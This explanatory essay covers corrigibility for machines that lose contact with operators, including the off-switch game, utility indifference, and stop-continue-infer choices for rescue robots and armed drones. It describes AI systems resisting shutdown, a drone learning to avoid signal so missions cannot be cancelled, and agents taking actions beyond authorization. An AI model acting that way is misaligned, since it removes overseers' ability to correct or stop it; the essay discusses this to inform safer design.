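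It is hard to build an AI system that accepts shutdown, because a system that pursues almost any goal can't achieve it while switched off and so has a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues examined a fix that adjusts the system's score so that it does equally well whether or not someone presses the off button. The system then has no reason to prevent the button from being pressed, but also no reason to keep the button working. A drone built this way wouldn't use any of its battery to climb above a hill and regain its link to its operator. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

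Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 with the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much people would value the result, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or let a person decide. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, the robot gains this much by deferring:

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

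E is the average over what the robot thinks possible. The gain is never negative, and it is larger when the robot is less sure whether the action would be good or bad.

Suppose a rescue robot finds someone trapped under a beam in a collapsed building. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its crew, who know the building, would want it to lift the beam (*U* = 10), and a 40 percent chance that lifting would bring down the ceiling (*U* = −10). On average, acting at once is worth 2. If the robot asks first, the crew will approve the lift only when it is safe, so asking is worth 6.

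Without a link, the robot can't ask a person whether to lift the beam. By its own estimate of the odds, lifting has an expected value of 2 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so it lifts. The uncertainty that made it defer to people no longer stops it from acting. Its estimate could also be wrong, and if the true chance of a safe lift is 45 percent, the expected value of lifting is −1.

Waiting for the link to return may be better than either option. If each hour of delay lowers the value of asking by 1 and the link comes back after three hours, asking then is still worth 3, more than lifting the beam now. After five hours, asking would be worth only 1. How long to wait therefore depends on the survivor's condition and how soon the link is likely to return, and the robot may know little about either.

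A machine can be corrigible even when no correction can reach it. A corrigible machine keeps to the limits people set earlier, tries to restore contact, keeps an accurate record of what it does, and obeys once the link returns. It also doesn't avoid contact, though training could accidentally teach it to. If a drone's training counts every cancelled mission as a failure, the drone may learn to fly through valleys with no signal because crews can't cancel missions there. Developers could prevent this by leaving cancelled missions out of the score.

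### Stop, continue or infer

Designers still have to decide what a machine should do until the link returns. It can stop, continue as instructed, or infer what its operators would want if they had its sensor data. Suppose a rescue robot loses its link after being told to search one floor and return. Or suppose an armed drone loses its link 40 seconds before reaching an artillery gun that its pilot selected, and an ambulance has just pulled up beside the gun.

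| Response | Rescue robot | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Waits where it is, and nobody learns about the survivor | Turns away, which the enemy can also cause by jamming |
| Continue as instructed | Finishes the floor, then returns with the survivor's location | Hits the gun and probably the ambulance |
| Infer what people would want | Leaves early to report the survivor, or lifts the beam | Calls off the attack, or looks for another target |

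Stopping is the worst choice for the robot, because the survivor gets no help and the robot may block a stairwell. Turning away is the drone's safest choice for people nearby. Continuing is predictable and works fairly well for the robot, although it delivers its report late. It fails badly for the drone, because the situation has changed since the pilot gave the order.

Inferring what absent operators would want can produce both the best and the worst results. The crew would almost certainly want the robot to leave early to report a survivor, and it can go back and finish the search if that's wrong. Lifting the beam, however, could kill someone. The drone's pilot would probably call off the attack on seeing the ambulance, but nobody authorized the drone to pick another target instead.

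A sensible rule would therefore let a machine infer that it should do less than its instructions allow, but not that it should do more. It could cancel or postpone an attack but never choose a new target. For the rescue robot, people could make an exception for steps that are easy to undo, such as leaving early. They could list these steps before the mission so that the robot doesn't have to judge which ones qualify.

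The rule can also stop attacks that the crews wanted. In the earlier example of 700 jammed attacks, the crews would have called off 14 and wanted the other 686. An onboard model that recognises 10 of the 14 but mistakenly cancels 5 percent of the rest would prevent 10 wrong attacks and about 34 wanted ones. The enemy could increase the mistaken cancellations by parking fake ambulances beside its guns. Many people would still accept that trade-off, though an army that is losing a war might not.

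### Narrow models or general agents

A narrow vision network under fixed rules can't make long plans or work out that it is being tested, so ordinary trials predict its behavior better than they predict a more capable model's. It also needs less power and memory, and testers can describe its job in a sentence. But it responds only to what its designers prepared it for. If nobody gave it a category for ambulances and a rule about them, it will strike a gun as instructed even when an ambulance is beside it.

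A general agent could recognise the ambulance, understand why it matters and call off the attack without a specific rule for that case. It could also read a repair manual or replan a search after a wall collapses. But it can go wrong in many more ways, and its developers get weaker evidence from tests. An enemy might even mislead it with a painted sign, which wouldn't work on a network that only detects trucks and can't read.

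Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent's good performance in one place carried over poorly to another. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, and Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. With improved models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Staff there could watch the agent, and the company could switch it off.

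They also argue that the EU's AI Act assumes developers can define a system's limits at release and that its risks will stay fairly stable. Those assumptions fit a truck detector much better than an agent that can plan and adapt.

Designers could combine the general agent with the narrow system by reducing the agent's authority when the link fails. While people are in contact, the agent can propose routes and targets for them to approve. Without contact, the narrow system carries out the last approved plan, and the agent may only call off an action or choose from the short list of reversible steps. The agent can then still call off an attack that would hit the people beside the ambulance, and if it is wrong or has been fooled, the drone cancels a planned attack rather than starting a new one.

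Letting an onboard agent veto actions works less well where stopping is dangerous. An agent that wrongly vetoes a supply run could leave wounded soldiers without blood, and one that vetoes a submarine's return could strand it under the ice. Designers of those machines would have to prevent the agent from vetoing some actions, such as returning to base.
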